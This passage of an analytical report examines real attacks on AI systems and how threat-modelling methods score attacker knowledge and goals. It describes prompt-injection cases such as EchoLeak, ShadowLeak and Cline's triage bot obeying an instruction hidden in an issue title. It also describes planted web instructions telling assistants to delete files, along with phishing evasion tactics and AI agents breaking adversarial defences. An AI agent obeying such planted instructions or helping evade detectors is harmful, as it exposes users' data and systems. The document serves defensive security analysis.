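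The attacker in this scenario had no account with the victim's organisation, couldn't query its Copilot and didn't need the model's parameters. The model's mistake alone would not have leaked anything. The attack also had to get past a filter for hidden instructions and several controls on what could leave the system, so the attacker needed to know a good deal about those safeguards.

Copilot's permissions limited the damage an attack could do. It could read whatever the employee could read, so an attack on a finance director would expose more than an attack on an intern. It couldn't send emails on its own, and the flaw gave an attacker no obvious way to delete files or make payments.

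Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft knew of no victims among its customers. It still rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 because of its potential harm, although the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Exploiting an earlier flaw in the same product took one more step, a click by the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a malicious email could make Copilot gather sensitive information and put it in a link, which sent the data out only if the user clicked it. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. People click on links all the time, so needing a click is a weak safeguard, but it gives the victim a chance to stop the attack.

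Other safeguards may miss an attack because they are in the wrong place. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, could have let an attacker take information from a user's Gmail account. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and it also had no known victims.

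Researchers keep finding such flaws. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

In February 2026 an attack did reach the public. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an AI bot to sort users' problem reports. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account in which somebody hid an instruction in the title of one report, the bot followed it, and the attacker obtained the credential Cline used to publish its software. On 17 February the attacker published an unauthorised version of the tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that this version was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reported roughly 4,000 downloads.

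The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. Cline found no malicious code in it. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The documented harm was therefore modest. Users had to remove unwanted software that had extensive access to their computers. The number of people affected may also have been below 4,000, because the same computer can download the altered version more than once.

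The attacker's motive remains unclear. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) found the evidence more consistent with a security researcher's demonstration than with a malicious campaign. In a statement linked from the AI Incident Database, the researcher who discovered the weakness denied testing it on Cline's own repository.

An attacker who wanted to steal passwords could have used the same credential to send malware to the same users, with no more knowledge or access. The harm stayed low because the actual attacker chose to install something less harmful.

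### What makes a deployment more dangerous

Giving a system more autonomy removes a person who might have caught the mistake. In the stop-sign example, removing the driver might raise the chance that nobody reacts in time from 20% to 80%, making a collision four times as likely. But companies that build driverless cars may also add maps and sensors. If those reduce the chance that the error goes unchecked to 2%, a collision is less likely than it was with a driver. The level of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to severity unless one also knows what replaced the human.

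Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a patch on a stop sign fools a camera's model, and a second check normally misses one stop sign in ten. If the patch doesn't affect the second check, that check catches nine in ten of the camera's errors. If the second check is another camera with a similar model, the patch might fool it 80% of the time, so it would catch only two in ten. Similarly, when a second language model reviews an agent's actions and reads the same malicious email, the email might fool both models.

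Permissions are often easiest to change, because a developer can restrict them without knowing how to make the model more robust. A bot that sorts problem reports doesn't need access to the credentials used to publish the product. Internal tools need limits too, since an attacker may reach them another way. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools in a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange.

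Some mistakes are easy to reverse. An email filed in the wrong folder can be moved back, and a deleted document may survive in a backup. But nobody can recall a leaked contract or undo a collision. Irreversible actions like these need a check beforehand, whereas a log or an alarm may be enough for the rest. Even an irreversible step can leave time to limit the damage. The attacker obtained Cline's credential on 27 January but didn't use it until three weeks later. If Cline had cancelled the credential in the meantime, the attacker couldn't have used it.

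Finally, harm grows with the number of systems that share a weakness. A patch on a stop sign affects only the vulnerable cars that drive past it, but a flaw in a central service exposes every customer at once. A central flaw can also be fixed faster. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Cline could withdraw its altered release within hours, but people who had already installed it had to check their own computers.

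## What do real attackers know, and what do they do?

Most of the attackers in published experiments are researchers who want to find out what is possible. A criminal usually wants money and has no reason to use a clever method when a crude one works. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do to machine-learning systems and found very little in public records. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, but a search for "evasion" returned two results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

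### A month of phishing pages

The researchers then turned to a security company whose product detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that looks for forms to fill in. It scores how likely each page is to be phishing, blocks or allows the clear cases, and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts.

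A phisher can learn very little about this detector. To see its verdict on even one page, they would have to subscribe to the product, visit their own page and wait for the company to add it to a blocklist.

Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to imitations of the 40 websites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. By then they had looked at 4,600 pages, so about 2% qualified. The detector was uncertain about the others for reasons other than deliberate evasion, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data.

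The 100 pages used these tactics, and some pages used more than one:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

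None of these tactics requires knowledge of the model. Phishers have used blurring, cropping and similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

The researchers can't rule out that some attackers calculated gradients. A blurred logo could come from a guess or an optimisation, and they say the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

The study also covers only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a page fooled the detector completely, the detector allowed it and no analyst saw it. The best attacks are the most likely to be missed this way. Suppose phishers made 900 crude pages and 100 sophisticated ones, and the detector was uncertain about 10% of the crude pages and 1% of the sophisticated ones. The analysts would see 90 crude pages and one sophisticated page, so only about 1% of the attacks they saw would be sophisticated, compared with 10% of all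 attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tactics are common and partly work, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

### The man in the wigs

The people who held masks and photographs up to ID.me's cameras in 2020 needed no more knowledge than the phishers did. The company's count of more than 80,000 attempts is similarly incomplete, because it includes only the attempts ID.me noticed.

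According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, at least one man used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me's checks, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes what appears to be the same scheme, in which a man forged licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in a wig. He then wore the same wig for the selfie that ID.me compared with the licence.

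If so, the face-recognition model compared two pictures of the same man and correctly matched them. The mistake was accepting the licence. A perfectly robust model would have made the same decision, and knowing its parameters would not have helped him.

### Researchers against Cylance and Proofpoint

ATLAS also describes demonstrations by security researchers, who tend to study their targets much more closely. In 2019 a team from Skylight found a way to get malware past Cylance's detector. The researchers had a copy of the product and had read Cylance's patents and public talks. They turned on detailed logging, which revealed how the product scored each file, and used the scores to work out which properties counted for or against a file. They also discovered a second model that could overrule the first. They got this second model to approve malware by adding material from harmless files to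 it.

In the same year, other researchers attacked Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them. The surrogate showed which words made an email look safer or more suspicious, and the researchers used what they learned to write emails that scored better on the real filter.

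Both teams started without the model's parameters and became gray-box attackers by learning what they needed from information that the products exposed. The Skylight team's most useful discovery was that one model could overrule another. This was part of the product's overall design, so an attacker who had only the first model's parameters would have missed it.

The researchers' methods had an advantage over a forged licence because the same added material could disguise many different malicious files. But the demonstrations caused no reported harm, whereas the man in the wigs, who apparently knew nothing about the model, was part of a multimillion-dollar fraud.

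### Why crude methods are often enough

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the choice of methods mainly by cost. Attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect to gain more than they spend. For a phisher who makes n pages, the calculation might look like this:

$$\text{expected profit} = n\,(pG - c) - F$$

Here p is the chance that a page gets past the detector, G is what the phisher earns if it does, c is the cost of making each page, and F is the cost of developing the method. Suppose G is $200 and c is $1. Blurring the logo works 20% of the time and costs nothing to develop, so the phisher earns $39 per page on average. A method based on a surrogate model works 60% of the time and earns $119 per page, but costs $2,000 to develop. It overtakes blurring only after 25 pages. (All these figures are invented.)

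If the security company learns to recognise the sophisticated pages after the first 20, the phisher earns $380 from them, compared with $780 from blurring. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a discussion that the paper quotes. In his view, the expense lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious trait by which they could all be detected, rather than in calculating an adversarial example.

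If the company improves its detector so that blurring never works, the sophisticated method becomes worthwhile after 17 pages, before the company has learned to recognise it. Sophisticated attacks may therefore be absent only because attackers haven't needed them yet, and a defence that stops crude attacks could lead attackers to start using sophisticated ones.

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them, without changing how the pages looked. They could query the detectors as often as they liked and see the scores, which a real phisher normally can't do. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they made.

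| Place | Queries |
|---|---|
| First | 320 |
| Second | 343 |
| Third | 608 |
| Fourth | 9,982 |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build surrogate models. After seeing that the leading team had used only a few hundred queries, they dropped the idea and relied on their detailed knowledge of HTML, the language of web pages. They finished on the 42nd and last day, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. A criminal would probably rather have a working attack a month earlier than save 288 queries. The winners spent some of the time waiting to see how others were doing, so the difference in days exaggerates the difference in effort.

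The fourth team probably automated its queries, which would be harder against a real service. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, according to an insider account that one of the paper's authors helped write. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth layer, the one most research papers attack, examines the content of a post.

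A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The same post may also get different responses at different times, because Facebook might remove it, ban the account, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait. This makes it hard to use the responses as scores or labels. An attacker who stole all the content classifier's parameters would still have to get past the other three layers.

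Published research rarely tests real machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on a real system. Of the 88 papers, 63% used images as test data and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions, where attackers have an obvious reason to evade detection.

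### Hidden instructions on the web

Anyone who can edit a web page can attempt prompt injection at almost no cost. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this includes the site's owner and people who post comments, as well as outside attackers.

In 2026 Google published the results of searching the public web for known patterns of prompt injection. It used data from a collection that adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google focused on static websites, including blogs and forums, and left out social media.

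Some site owners wrote the instructions to give AI systems helpful guidance, improve their own search rankings or keep AI systems away. Others wrote them to extract or destroy data. Some pages, for example, told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google thought this simple instruction was unlikely to work. Most of the people who wrote the instructions seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and they had not copied the more advanced techniques that researchers have published.

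Deleting someone's files is a much more harmful goal than anything most phishers attempt on a single page. The expected harm was still low, because these attackers apparently knew little about how to get a model to follow their instructions, and many assistants don't have permission to delete files.

Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary of Google's findings on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. A comparison of two months is a weak basis for a forecast, but at that rate detections would triple in a year. The percentage doesn't show how many pages there were or whether any of them fooled an assistant. Google expects such attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as automation makes them cheaper. That would lower F in the phisher's calculation, so methods that weren't profitable in 2022 may become profitable.

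Two security companies have also found such instructions on real websites. Forcepoint published its results in the same week as Google, and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described its own in *Fooling AI Agents*.

Searches like Google's are likely to miss the most dangerous cases. They look for known patterns, so they can overlook an instruction with unfamiliar wording. They also cover only websites, though SecurityWeek notes that researchers have planted instructions in emails and developer resources too. An attacker targeting one company through a flaw like EchoLeak would send an email, which no web crawler would see.

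### The Binance theft

The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. In the sequence of events that *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) takes from Binance's own report, one of the company's AI tools played a part, but too small a part to count the whole sum as damage from an attack on AI.

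| Date | What the attackers did | Used the AI tool? |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets, to download a tampered programming tool through a search advertisement | No |
| September | Posed as an employer and got engineer B to run a "coding test" containing malware on his work computer | No |
| 20 October | Took over the computers of engineer A and another wallet engineer, C, from engineer B's computer | Yes |
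| After 20 October | Found a token on engineer A's computer that allowed its holder to deploy software | No |
| 29 October | Used engineer C's computer and engineer A's credentials to run a script that made the wallets send out their funds | No |

Binance had noticed the infection in June, replaced the computer and changed the passwords. By then the attackers knew what engineer A did and who his colleagues were, which seems to have been some of the most valuable knowledge in the attack. When the script ran, five wallets sent more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance's response led to about $2.85 billion being frozen.

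In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the use of the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps required a model.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the attackers tricked the tool's model into doing something forbidden or used access that engineer B already had. Only the first would be an attack on the model itself. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem. The theft may not have depended on the tool, because attackers who control one computer inside a company often have other ways to reach others, though the tool may have made that step quicker or harder to notice.

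The attackers needed to know which employees could reach the wallets, and what the tool and the stolen token would let them do, but they didn't need to know the model's parameters in either case.

Segal also pointed out that companies may hear about such attacks late, because an employee who suspects that a coding test contained malware can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. He had no information that this happened at Binance, but employees at any company have the same reason to stay quiet.

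### What companies notice and report

Surveys can uncover attacks that never reach the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some had encountered evasion or poisoning attacks on their own organisations' systems. But ordinary security problems, such as weak access control, botnets and the theft of computing resources, were also common and seemed to worry respondents more. When respondents dismissed an attack as irrelevant, it was often because of how their organisation used the model. For instance, an attacker can't easily poison a model if none of its training data come from outside the organisation.

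Respondents may also have missed attacks. Only 28.7% said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and the researchers found that respondents tended to confuse attacks with ordinary malfunctions. If a spam filter lets a message through, its owner may record a mistake without asking whether somebody caused it deliberately. People who knew more about such attacks were more concerned about them, perhaps because they understood the danger better, or perhaps because having studied it kept it in mind.

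The same team later asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to one of their AI projects (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). About a third (32.8%) said that outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A quarter (25.1%) said that outsiders had no access at all, and only 1.8% said that they had access to everything.

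The researchers compared these answers with what six well-known types of attack require, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing. Every type was possible against some of the projects, but published attacks often assumed too much. Attacks that query a model tended to need more queries than real services would allow, and poisoning attacks tended to need control of an unrealistically large share of the training data. More recent attacks need far fewer queries and a far smaller share of the data, so this criticism is now partly out of date.

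Insiders, whom the survey considered separately, can still attack a model when outsiders lack access to it. Binance's attackers began as outsiders but gained an insider's access by taking over an employee's computer.

The 2023 survey is also a poor guide to today's language-model products. The researchers recruited people who built or maintained their own models or data systems, and didn't send the questionnaire to those who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. They would therefore have excluded a company that connects a model bought from a supplier to its email, even though any stranger can send input to such a system.

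## How do threat-modelling methods score the attacker's knowledge and goal?

Few companies can afford to defend a model against every known attack. Threat modelling is a procedure for deciding which attacks to deal with. The methods differ in detail, but a carmaker worried about its sign-reading model would typically go through these steps:

1. List the assets and the harms. The assets include the model, its parameters and its training data. The harms include a car running a stop sign and a competitor copying the model.
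2. Describe the attackers: who they are, what they want, what they know and what they can do.
3. Trace the attack paths. A vandal might download a similar model, design a patch that fools it, print the patch and stick it on a sign.
4. Rate how feasible each path is and how much harm it would do.
5. Decide what to fix. The carmaker can remove the feature, reduce the risk, pass some of it to an insurer or accept it.

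The attacker's knowledge matters at three of these steps. What the vandal knows at the start belongs in the second step, what they still have to find out is part of the path in the third, and the difficulty of finding it out affects the feasibility rating in the fourth. The attacker's goal determines which harms are on the list.

### Points for difficulty

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, provides one established way to rate an attack's feasibility. Its evaluation manual is *CEM:2022* (2022). According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), new evaluations have had to use the 2022 edition of the criteria since July 2024, with some exceptions.

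Evaluators give an attack points for five things it requires and add them up. More points mean a harder attack.

| What the attack requires | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 7 for up to two months, 10 for up to three, rising to 19 for more than six |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if shared under a confidentiality agreement, 7 if limited to certain teams, 11 if only a few individuals have it |
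| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if less than a day is enough, 4 for less than a month, 10 for a month or more |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with "Basic" potential could carry out the attack. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

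Expertise here means general skill, such as knowing how to attack an image classifier, while knowledge means information about this particular product. The factors can partly replace one another. On this scale, knowing the most closely guarded secret scores 11 points, slightly more than three months of work does. If an attacker could learn the same thing by querying the product for a few weeks, 11 points would overstate the secret's value.

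Common Criteria warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. They are meant to make judgements more consistent, and are not based on data about attacks on neural networks.

### A sign reader, scored twice

Suppose an expert who has the sign reader's parameters can design a patch that hides a stop sign from it. The work takes up to a month and needs only a printer, a rented graphics processor and a car borrowed for an afternoon to test the patch. The two columns below differ only in whether the carmaker keeps the parameters secret. The scores are illustrative judgements using the Common Criteria points.

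| Factor | Secret parameters | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 11 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 (High) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |

Publishing the parameters lowers the rating by two bands. If no other attack succeeded, the sign reader could pass at four of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability testing with secret parameters, but only at the lowest two with published ones.

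In an intermediate case, the carmaker might adapt an open-weight model and keep the adapted version private. Common Criteria suggests a knowledge score between 0 and 3 for an altered version of a public design, depending on how much the alterations matter.

However, secrecy is worth fewer than 11 points if the attacker has another way in. They could build patches on public surrogate models and test them on a rented car, as researchers did with four commercial cars. Say this takes two months (7 points), an expert (6) and a few weeks' access to the car (4). The total is 17, or Moderate. A product fails its evaluation if any successful attack scores too low, so its resistance depends on the easiest one:

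$$\text{resistance} = \min_{\text{successful paths}} (\text{time} + \text{expertise} + \text{knowledge} + \text{opportunity} + \text{equipment})$$

The easiest path scores 17 instead of 22 when the parameters are secret, and 11 when they are published. Secrecy therefore adds six points of resistance, provided that a surrogate attack works on this car. Most surrogate attacks in the four-car test failed, but the scoring doesn't account for success rates, because evaluators classify attacks only as successful or unsuccessful. They can adjust the rating of an attack that relies on unlikely chance events, but the basic table doesn't specify by how much.

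The total can also mislead when many attackers can reuse one person's work. Once someone posts a working patch online, a layman can download and print it the same day. That attack scores about 1 point, however hard the original research was. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) therefore scores finding an attack separately from exploiting it, although evaluators still add the two scores. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, lists a maximum of 9 points for knowledge when finding an attack on a smartcard and 5 when exploiting it. It also calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic", but neither scale gives points for how many devices one attack can reach.

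### Where the goal comes in

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, lets carmakers rate feasibility with the same five factors. They rate impact separately, by the consequences for safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy, and then combine the two ratings into a risk value.

Publishing the model's parameters makes the stop-sign attack more feasible but doesn't change its impact, since a collision does the same damage either way. If the attacker instead uses an equally difficult patch to hide a no-parking sign, the feasibility points stay the same but the impact is lower, because the worst likely outcome is a fine.

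This separation is useful but imperfect, because the attacker's goal can also affect feasibility. For example, faking a sign was easier than hiding one from a car that remembers signs. Each goal therefore needs its own attack path, scored separately.

Threat-modelling methods treat the attacker's goal in the ordinary sense, such as money or revenge, mainly as motivation. Common Criteria describes motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points. A highly motivated attacker is more likely to attempt an attack and more willing to acquire the skill and equipment it requires. But according to the manual, motivation is difficult to turn into a probability of attack except at the extremes. The carmaker therefore can't tell from a rating of 11 points whether anyone wants to hide stop signs from its cars.

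### The strongest attacker and the least feasible attack

Researchers treat the white-box attacker as the strongest, yet the points method rates an attack that needs secret parameters as less feasible. The two views are compatible because researchers ask what somebody could do with the parameters, while the points measure how hard it is to get into that position. Overall success depends on both:

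$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{k} P(\text{attacker has knowledge } k) \cdot P(\text{success} \mid k)$$

As an invented example, suppose a patch works 90% of the time if its designer has the parameters and 20% of the time otherwise, and that one attacker in a hundred can obtain secret parameters. The average success rate is then 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 20%, or about 21%. If the carmaker publishes the parameters and every attacker uses them, the average rises to 90% because white-box attackers have become more common, although each is no more effective than before.

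The same effect appears in Shapira and colleagues' assessment of an email filter using the FRAME method. An attacker who has the filter's real training data can build a better surrogate than one who collects similar emails from public sources. But the real data are harder to get, so the attack using them scored 6.5 out of 10 for risk, compared with 6.9 for the attack using public data. The highest score, 7.5, went to an attacker who just keeps sending altered emails and checks which ones arrive.

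### Four methods made for AI

Methods designed for AI systems treat knowledge and goals in quite different ways.

| Method | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's severity classification | Not a listed factor | Sets most of the severity, through what the attacker gains |
| OWASP's AIVSS | Largely taken for granted | Enters through the harm, including what a hijacked agent could do |
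| MITRE ATLAS | Appears as steps the attacker takes to get it | Appears as the purpose of each step, without a score |
| FRAME | Lowers feasibility, or rules an attack out | Enters through the owner's ratings of 11 possible impacts |

Microsoft uses its classification to decide how urgently to fix flaws reported in its AI products. It rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. By these rules, EchoLeak would be Critical and the earlier Copilot flaw that needed a click would be Important. Microsoft applies the same two ratings to adversarial examples, such as images with altered pixels.

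For attacks that extract information, the severity depends on how confidential the information is:

| What the attacker can do | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Critical | Important | Low |
| Reconstruct training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Find out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |

Microsoft counts membership inference attacks only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result, which would exclude many of the attacks that Jebreel and colleagues reviewed.

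Publishing a model's parameters lowers Microsoft's severity rating for model theft from Critical to Low, because there is nothing left to steal. In the Common Criteria rating, publication makes attacks that use the parameters easier. A company that looked only at the theft rating could conclude that publication had made the model safer.

Microsoft also gives "consideration" to how easy a flaw is to exploit, so an attacker's need for secret knowledge might still influence a decision, but the tables don't show by how much. They also leave out physical injury, which makes them a poor fit for a sign reader. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating. It decides only whether to investigate the content, partly by asking whether the information was already available elsewhere.

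OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, bases its method on CVSS, the usual system for scoring software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges they need and what damage follows. Under its rules, assessors assume that the attacker already knows the target well, so keeping a design secret does little to lower a product's score.

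AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes version 0.8, from March 2026, which adds factors for AI agents to CVSS 4.0, including how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. The same flaw can therefore score higher in an agent that makes payments by itself than in one that only drafts replies. *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, which introduced an earlier version, also lists "goal manipulation", but this refers to an attacker changing the agent's goal and doesn't measure what the attacker wants.

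MITRE ATLAS groups attackers' techniques by purpose, such as gathering information about the target, gaining access to a model or causing damage. An assessor can use it to trace the path of an attacker who learns during the attack, recording "query the service, train a surrogate, test the patch" as successive steps. ATLAS doesn't assign severity scores, so the assessor needs another method to compare the severity of different paths.

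### How FRAME calculates a score

Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME for people who know their own system but aren't experts in adversarial attacks. The system's owner picks one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Three of them are about knowledge: how easily the attacker could find out the exact training data, how easily they could collect similar data, and how much they know about the model. Another is about whether users see the model's scores, only its decisions, or nothing.

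The software then rates each type of attack. For an attack that can be carried out in only one way, digitally or physically, the calculation is:

$$\text{risk score} = 10 \times \text{feasibility} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{impact}$$

The three factors each range from 0 to 1. Feasibility comes from the owner's answers, the success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems, and the impact comes from the owner's estimate of how much harm each kind of failure would do.

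FRAME is stricter about knowledge than Common Criteria because it gives a white-box attack a score of zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. In the sign-reader example, if the parameters were secret, FRAME would remove the white-box attack from the list and leave the surrogate attack. That is reasonable for an outsider with no way to get the parameters, but it could hide the danger from an outsider who might bribe an employee, so the owner would have to assess the employee as a separate attacker.

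The attacker's goal affects the score through the impact ratings. For a model that ranks product reviews, the highest-rated privacy attack scored only 2.7, because the model's owners cared more about dishonest sellers manipulating the ranking. The email filter's highest-rated privacy attack, which reconstructs emails from the training data, scored 6.2.

The method has some technical problems. Shapira and colleagues state that the impact should rise with the number and severity of the harms, but their printed formula does the opposite:

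$$I = \prod_{i} (1 - s_i)$$

Here sᵢ is the severity of harm i. Two harms with severities of 0.9 and 0.5 give an impact of 0.05, whereas a single harm with a severity of 0.5 gives 0.5. Subtracting the product from 1 would give 0.95 and 0.5, which fits the description, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

The calculation for a defended model is harder to justify. To estimate the effect of adversarial training on the review-ranking model, Shapira and colleagues multiplied the top attack's risk score by 30%, its success rate after training. This reduced the score from 5.98 to 1.80, below the 2.85 of an attack that slows the system down. But the original score already included the success rate before training. If that rate was 60%, for instance, training would only have halved it, so the correct new score would be 2.99 and the attack would still be the top risk.

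FRAME also takes its success rates from papers that set different limits on the attacker and define success differently. A language model extracted the figures, and a manual check of 50 records gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. FRAME's scores are therefore better for deciding which attacks to examine than for choosing between two attacks rated 2.7 and 2.8.

### Would two assessors agree?

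Shapira and colleagues asked three experts to judge FRAME's results for six real systems, and the experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. This doesn't test whether assessors agree, because the experts saw FRAME's ranking first, discussed it as a group and gave a joint answer. A better test would have each expert rank the attacks without seeing any other ranking. The experts did point out that FRAME leaves out the number of queries an attack needs, although a large number might expose the attacker.

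Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw, EchoLeak, scores in different CVSS severity bands.

Using points doesn't remove this problem. In the sign-reader example, a second evaluator might reasonably decide that whole teams at the carmaker can see the parameters and give that knowledge 7 points instead of 11, which lowers the total to 18, or Moderate. A third might keep the 11 points but allow two months for the attack and require experts in both machine learning and cars, which raises the total to 27, or Beyond High. Both judgements are defensible, yet the results are two bands apart. If evaluators record the reasons for every score, others can at least see where they disagree.

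### When AI supplies the expertise

Common Criteria recognises that an attack needs less expertise once other people have made and distributed easy tools for it. AI systems that can devise attacks take this further, because they can also adapt an attack to a new target. If such a system lets a layman do what used to require an expert, the expertise score falls from 6 to 0:

| Attack on the sign reader | With an expert | Layman with AI |
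|---|---|---|
| Using secret parameters | 22 (High) | 16 (Moderate) |
| Using surrogates and a rented car | 17 (Moderate) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |
| Using published parameters | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) | 5 (Basic) |

AI could also save time. If it cut the surrogate attack from two months to one, that attack would fall to 8 points, and the rating would be Basic whether or not the carmaker published the parameters. Keeping them secret would still make the attack somewhat harder, but no longer by enough to change the rating. The attacker would still need the car and a chance to put up the patch.

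One test of how much expertise AI can replace is *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which measured whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. An AI agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images to alter within the usual limits. It succeeded if it reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

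| Model running the agent | Teaching exercises broken | Researchers' own code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% of 24 | 13% of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% of 24 | 21% of 51 |

One caption in the paper gives 17% instead of 13%. Either way, the agents did far worse on real research code than on exercises written to be easy to analyse. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures on real code came at the first stage, getting the defence running in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a popular software library.

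Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At $0.51 per defence and a 13% success rate, breaking one real defence costs about $4 on average. An attacker can rely on that average only if they are free to choose among many products and not set on one particular target.

These results date from March 2025, and current models are much better programmers, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The AI agents in the 2026 *Claudini* experiments were far more successful against a defended language model. Their task was different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress since 2025, but their success suggests that an expertise score of 6 is already too high for some attacks.

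In both studies, the agents had access to the model they were attacking. The studies show that AI can replace an expert once the attacker has the necessary information, which is a reason to lower the expertise score but not the knowledge score. An assessor who lowers both needs separate evidence that AI also helps attackers discover information a company keeps secret.

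## Should defenders assume that the attacker knows everything?

Common Criteria gives a carmaker credit for keeping its model's parameters secret. Cryptographers are more suspicious of secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should have to stay secret, and users should be able to change it at will. Armies were then sending more messages by telegraph, and the enemy could capture their codebooks on the battlefield.

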